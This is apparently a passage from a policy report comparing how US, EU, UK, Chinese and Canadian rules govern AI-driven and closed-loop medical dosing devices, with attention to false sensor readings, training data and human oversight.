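The FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance also advises that devices verify data integrity by checking that incoming data have not been altered in transit, have the expected format and, where appropriate, fall within safe limits. These checks can stop an attacker who changes a glucose reading between the sensor and the pump, but they don't help with a reading that was already false when the sensor sent it.

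Another part of the Act, Section 515C, lets the FDA authorize changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. For AI software, the FDA recommends that the plan describe each intended change, what could go wrong, and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test it.

This should help manufacturers correct errors quickly. It also means the FDA may review the method for making new versions without reviewing each version before release. Whether the plan keeps a retrained dosing policy from repeating the old one's mistakes depends largely on how carefully the company checks the new records and whether its test data have the same errors. The FDA can also limit what may change, as it did with the dosing logic of UpDoc's insulin app.

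### Generative AI and autonomous devices

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind language-model agents. The agency asked for comments on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterward (FDA, 2026). The paper has 26 questions but isn't guidance and proposes no policy changes (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

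The paper suggests rating each function on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving general information, to giving information that directs an action, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. An agent that raises a patient's spironolactone by itself would rate high on both. An agent that drafts the same change for a doctor would rate lower on independence, though a wrong dose would be just as harmful if the doctor approved it.

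Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that functions for patients may need stronger controls, because patients are less able to recognize a mistake. That is a good reason to be careful with contaminated data, but patients sometimes know things about their own treatment that clinicians don't. For example, the woman whose record wrongly listed spironolactone knew that a hospital had stopped one of her pills.

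The FDA is also considering testing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals test doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes benchmark tests outside the clinic, followed by confirmation with clinical evidence. This approach would suit a system that can handle many different conversations, since no manufacturer could test them all. But a device could pass by answering accurate cases well and still do badly when the record is false, so some test cases would need to contain errors.

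Monitoring after sale could be harder when a device depends on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that another company supplies and can change. Katten notes that manufacturers may need to monitor that model as well as their own. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the ideas for controls after sale may require new legal powers, while those for design and premarket review appear to fit existing processes. The paper also includes questions about agentic systems. These matter for the companies in ADVOCATE, which have to apply for FDA authorization before the agency has settled its approach.

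MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's app is a borderline case because its language model doesn't calculate the dose.

### The arguments over looser and stricter rules

The agency received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

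The business case for regulatory restraint is that slow or unclear rules keep useful products from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment. A stricter accuracy rule could have kept a useful glucose sensor from patients. The Dexcom G6 would have failed if the FDA had required 90% of low readings, instead of 85%, to be within 15 mg/dL. Control-IQ's main trial used that sensor, and people in the trial spent much more time in the target range.

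According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said the old decision-support guidance forced developers to add artificial choices even when medical guidelines supported one best treatment. The criticism was reasonable, because a longer list does little to protect a patient from contaminated data. Every option on it may rest on the same false potassium result.

The FDA's evidence for its concern about automation bias is also thin. Its decision-support guidance relies on a single 2004 conference paper about time-critical decision systems. The FDA has little reason to drop the concern, however, because it could now cite better evidence, including the experiment in which wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy.

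People who want stricter rules can reply that enforcement discretion lets some treatment software reach clinics without FDA review. The remaining safeguard is a clinician, who may see only the data that misled the software. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants risk-based oversight of generative AI that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The Chamber also wants the rules to make clinician oversight central, so the two sides partly agree.

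Stricter rules could require manufacturers to test each closed-loop device with plausible false readings and publish how far the patient's true value moves before the device or a person corrects it. This would be more useful than requiring approval of every dose, which would make insulin pumps unusable. Manufacturers already have the simulations to do much of this testing. It would add some cost before sale but wouldn't interrupt anyone's treatment.

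## What the European Union and other regulators require

The European Union puts closed-loop treatment in its highest risk class but, like the FDA, doesn't require a person to approve each dose. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021 and covers devices with or without AI. The AI Act adds duties on training data, human oversight and security. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for AI in medical devices until August 2028. A pending proposal could remove most of them before they apply.

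### Closed-loop devices under the Medical Device Regulation

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. Slides from MDCPP give closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. A pump that reads glucose and sets the insulin dose fits the rule's description.

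Before a class III device goes on sale, a notified body must assess it. This is an independent organization, often a private company, that a national authority has approved for this work. It examines the manufacturer's quality system and the device's technical file, then audits the company at least once a year. The manufacturer must usually also run a clinical study.

In the United States, Control-IQ is a class II device, subject to FDA special controls written for insulin-dosing software. The EU's class III relies more on general requirements and the notified body's judgment, so the lower American class doesn't make the American rules weaker.

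Software that only recommends a dose falls under Rule 11, which sets the class by how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient. If the decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III too. Having a human make the decision therefore doesn't automatically put the software in a lower class. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a position paper from a German digital industry association, argues that the rule needs to change because it puts software in higher classes than the risk justifies.

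Johner Institute's *Closed-loop systems* points out that the MDR's safety requirements don't mention closed loops by name. Several general requirements still apply, and the table shows how much each would help if a glucose sensor always read 50 mg/dL too high.

| What the MDR requires | Effect on a sensor that reads 50 too high |
|---|---|
| Measurements accurate enough for the intended purpose | Could keep a bad design off the market, but wouldn't detect one faulty sensor in use |
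| Alarms for situations that could cause death or serious decline | The low-glucose alarm stays silent because it uses the same reading |
| Software that is reliable and limits the risk from a single fault | Helps if the manufacturer planned for a biased sensor |
| A way to prevent or reveal a dangerous amount of drug | Helps if the limit doesn't depend on the reading |
| Where appropriate, a way for home users to check that the device works | A fingertip blood test would reveal the error |

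The single-fault requirement could do the most good. If a manufacturer treats a biased sensor as a possible fault, it has to reduce the resulting risk as far as possible, and an alarm that uses the biased reading is a poor way to do that. But the requirement's effect depends largely on which faults the manufacturer lists and whether the notified body asks about any it left out.

The MDR itself sets no numerical accuracy limits for glucose sensors. The manufacturer must state the sensor's accuracy and show that it is good enough. This is more flexible than the American accuracy rule, but makes it harder for outsiders to know how accurate a sensor had to be.

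### Which dosing systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act defines AI partly by whether software infers how to produce its output. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A learned dosing policy is therefore clearly AI, while a fixed table of insulin rates probably isn't.

PID and predictive controllers are harder to classify. Regulation 2026/1744 lists the types of AI that assessment bodies can apply to handle, including expert systems, systems based on search and optimization, and agents. A predictive controller searches for the best insulin schedule at every step, so the list gives some reason to count it as AI. But the list describes the work of assessors and doesn't change the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Two pumps could therefore give the same overdose after the same false reading, and only one would have to meet the Act's requirements.

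AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside assessment. The 2026 regulation narrowed "safety component" to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. AI whose failure would endanger someone's health still counts, so labeling a dosing algorithm a convenience doesn't exempt it from the high-risk requirements.

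### Article 10: training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to control the quality of the data they use to train and test a high-risk system. They must document where the data came from, how they cleaned, labeled and combined them, and what they assume the data measure. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could affect health. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

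These duties would have been useful for the AI Clinician, because its developers would have had to justify averaging blood pressure over four hours and consider whether the records showed how ill each patient was. The Act can't guarantee a fix for either problem, because nobody can remove every error from old hospital records.

A new Article 4a lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when other data are not sufficient. A company developing an automatic oxygen controller could use such data to check whether its oximeter overestimates oxygen in people with darker skin. The company must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

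For high-risk systems that don't involve training a model, Article 10 covers only the test data. Whether or not a system involves training, Article 10 doesn't directly govern live readings. A developer may have complied fully with it even if a well-trained program receives a glucose reading of 250 when the true value is 100.

### Article 14: human oversight

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The manufacturer can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the user to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

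- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it, but it doesn't require a person to approve every dose. The Act requires confirmation of individual results in one case. At least two people must normally verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for medical treatment.

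An AI pump that doses overnight can probably comply if the manufacturer makes up for the sleeping supervisor with dose limits, fallback modes and alarms loud enough to wake someone. A stricter reading of "effectively" would rule out all such pumps, because a sleeping person can't effectively oversee anything. But that reading would ban a treatment that helps most of its users, and it leaves little room for the instruction to consider autonomy and context.

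The power to "reverse" an output is of little use once insulin is under the skin. The requirement for a safe stop is more useful because it would rule out, for example, a stop button that simply cuts off a norepinephrine infusion.

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is unusual in product law, but awareness alone probably won't protect patients much. Doctors with AI training in the 2025 GPT-4o trial still did worse with a flawed chatbot, and a reviewer who has only a false reading may approve the wrong dose even without automation bias. Article 14 would protect patients better from contaminated data if its technical standards required manufacturers to give reviewers an independent measurement, or at least tell them when to get one.

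### Article 15: errors, feedback loops and attacks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering false readings during use. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. That should include a drifting sensor or a result with the wrong unit. The Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this but doesn't specify how large an error a system must withstand.

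The article also covers "feedback loops," in which a system keeps learning after it goes on sale and its biased outputs become its later inputs. This is different from the control loop in a pump. A pump that adapts its background rate could have this problem if it learns from doses it gave because of false readings. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The wording clearly fits software that updates itself, but it fits less well when a hospital collects new records and the company later trains a separate version on them.

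Developers must take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to deliberate data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model fail. This would cover false records that someone deliberately adds to a warfarin dataset, and probably also an instruction hidden in a medical note to mislead a language-model agent. An honest mistake in the same note isn't an attack, so it would fall under the developer's broader duty to deal with errors.

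### Article 26: what hospitals must do

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system. A hospital would have to follow the system's instructions, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears dangerous. The hospital would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 26 doesn't mention time or independent evidence, though a reviewer needs both to catch an error. One could reasonably read the "support" it requires to include time. Under that reading, a hospital that gives one clinician 100 minutes to approve 300 insulin changes would have trouble showing that it complied.

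Hospitals must also ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. When a dosing program uses glucose results from arterial lines, for example, the hospital controls the flush bag and the sampling, so there is a good case that it would have to check both. But "representative" usually describes a dataset, and a court might hesitate to apply it to one diluted blood sample.

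A person who wears an insulin pump at home would have none of these duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. This is fair to patients, who shouldn't face legal penalties for failing to supervise their pumps. It also leaves the manufacturer with almost all of the responsibility for the most common form of automated dosing.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

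The European Union originally planned to apply these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. Its 2026 regulation delayed them by a year because technical standards and national assessment systems weren't ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), the regulation came into force on July 27, three days after publication.

| Date | What happens |
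|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for European Commission guidance on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules that limit duplicate duties |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under device law to apply for a role under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | Articles 10, 14, 15 and 26 begin to apply to AI in medical devices |

Until August 2028, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) remains the main protection for patients. Companies and hospitals that use AI must also take steps to help their staff understand it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

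Many devices will be exempt even after that date. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A pump with a learned controller that goes on sale in July 2028 could remain on the market for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030, which could matter for public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

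The exemption means manufacturers don't have to redesign products that already work. It also gives them a reason to avoid major changes, including ones that would make a pump better at detecting a faulty sensor. Fixing a small bug presumably wouldn't end the exemption, but retraining the dosing policy might.

The Commission's rules on duplicate duties could also weaken some requirements, because they can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already protects people at least as well. Article 26 isn't among them, so hospitals would keep their duties under it. The Commission would also have trouble justifying a limit on the automation-bias requirement, since the MDR contains nothing similar.

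### The proposal to put device law first

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed a larger change in COM(2025) 1023, its plan to simplify the MDR. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Medical devices are currently in Section A, where the Act applies alongside the product law. The proposal would move them to Section B, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly.

According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk duties would then cover medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to apply them. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when adopting such acts.

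Parliament voted for the move by a large majority on March 26, 2026, according to Medical Device Network (2026). But on May 7, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to leave devices in Section A, as Gleiss Lutz reports. They moved machinery to Section B instead. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) predicted that the dispute would continue in the MDR revision, and it has. Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on December 3, and its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text.

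Industry groups argue that companies would otherwise have to prove much the same things twice. *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), from the German medical technology association BVMed, adds that the standards and assessment bodies needed for the AI Act don't exist yet. In *Bitte um Unterstützung im Trilog zum AI Act*, a letter from the device maker Siemens Healthineers, Pfister (2026) asked the German digital ministry to back the move and described the sector's considerable efforts since 2024 to fit the two sets of rules together.

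Critics reply that device law has gaps the AI Act would fill. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 EU product laws and found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of them. It concludes that removing these products from the AI Act would amount to deregulation. After the December committee vote, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organizations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Testing companies have an interest in stricter rules because they earn money from assessments, and manufacturers have an interest in looser rules.

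The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, would prefer that lawmakers drop the move. If they go ahead, it wants them to copy the high-risk requirements and Article 26 into the MDR.

The industry is partly right that the rules overlap on contaminated data. The MDR already requires risk management, reliable software, accurate measurement and cybersecurity, and assessing these a second time would add little. The industry also had a strong complaint about missing standards, but the delay to 2028 resolves much of it. The overlap argument is weakest for training data, automation bias and hospitals' control of inputs, because the MDR has no close equivalent to the AI Act's requirements on these.

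The treatment of machinery suggests a better way to make the move. When lawmakers put machinery in Section B, they also required the Commission to write the AI Act's main requirements into machinery law, to take effect by August 2, 2028. A duty to take the requirements into account is weaker because it doesn't oblige the Commission to adopt anything by a particular date. The Bundesärztekammer's compromise would fix that weakness while still giving manufacturers a single main law to follow.

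### The United Kingdom

Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales) regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 22. A device that delivers a drug in a potentially hazardous way is in class IIb, one step below the highest class, and still needs an outside assessment. Great Britain also accepts devices that carry the EU's CE mark, so many pumps used there have gone through a European assessment.

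The 2002 regulations require accurate measurement, validated software, alarms on devices that monitor patients, and safeguards against delivering a dangerous amount of a drug. They don't require a person to approve individual doses. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents, which should help reveal faults that testing missed.

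British medicines law does require a human at an earlier stage, because the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 allow only certain health professionals to prescribe prescription-only drugs. An AI agent could draft a renewal for spironolactone but couldn't legally prescribe it. Once a doctor has prescribed insulin, this rule doesn't stop a pump from adjusting the dose.

The MHRA, the UK regulator, has been reviewing its approach to AI and in September 2025 set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR, so EU changes to it matter there too. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* covers the pending EU proposal.

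### China

China has the clearest ban on prescriptions written by AI. In 2022, the National Health Commission and the traditional medicine administration issued trial rules for online medical care. The rules require the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally. They bar clinics from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically and bar AI software from taking a doctor's place in providing care. An online clinic in China therefore couldn't run a system like Doctronic's once the system began renewing prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

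The ban applies to online care and to prescribing, so it doesn't require a doctor to approve each adjustment by an insulin pump. It also gives limited protection against contaminated data, because a doctor who relies on a record with a false potassium of 4.4 can personally prescribe the same dangerous dose of spironolactone.

A separate agency, the National Medical Products Administration, regulates devices. Its 2021 classification guidance puts AI software in class III, the highest, if it gives treatment advice such as guidance on medication and its algorithm isn't yet well established in medicine. The agency must then approve the product before sale. In its 2022 review guidance, the agency asks manufacturers how they collected, cleaned and labeled their data, and recommends testing the algorithm under difficult and adversarial conditions. The review guidance isn't legally binding, but a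 company that ignores it would have to justify its approach to the agency's reviewers.

### Canada

Canada's device regulations deal with automated dosing more directly than most. They sort devices into four classes, with the strictest requirements for class IV. A device that gives drugs in a potentially hazardous way is normally in class III, but it is in class IV if it controls the patient's treatment through a closed loop. Health Canada, the national regulator, reviews the evidence itself before granting a license.

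The regulations require devices to measure within tolerances that suit their purpose and software to perform as intended. Manufacturers must eliminate risks where they can, reduce the rest, and provide protection such as alarms. As in the EU, these duties could cover the risk from a biased sensor, but the regulations set no specific test for it and do not require a person to approve each dose.

In February 2025, Health Canada published guidance on devices that use machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, show that the data represent the patients who will use the device, and explain how they will monitor performance after sale. The guidance is advisory. A proposed general AI law, which would have added binding duties for high-impact systems, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

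### How the rules compare

| Jurisdiction | Approval of each automated dose | Ability to intervene | Duties on input data | Binding or advisory | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not required | User testing and training for insulin software; wider advice on takeovers | Sensor accuracy limits; safe response to out-of-range data | Special controls binding; closed-loop guidance advisory | Sensors 2018; insulin software 2019; guidance 2023 |
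| EU, device law | Not required | Alarms and safeguards against dangerous delivery | Accuracy suited to the purpose | Binding | May 2021 |
| EU, AI Act | Not required | Override and safe stop, in proportion to risk | Training data, resilience to errors and attacks, inputs that hospitals control | Binding once in effect | August 2, 2028, unless the pending proposal changes this |
| Great Britain | Not required, but a professional must prescribe the drug | Alarms and safeguards against dangerous delivery | Accuracy suited to the purpose | Binding | 2002; stricter monitoring since June 2025 |
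| China | Not required for devices; online doctors must issue prescriptions themselves | Part of the device's risk review | Advice on data quality and testing | Prescription rules binding; review guidance advisory | 2022 |
| Canada | Not required | Protection against risks, including alarms | Suitable measurement tolerances; advice on training data | Regulations binding; machine-learning guidance advisory | Regulations 1998; guidance 2025 |
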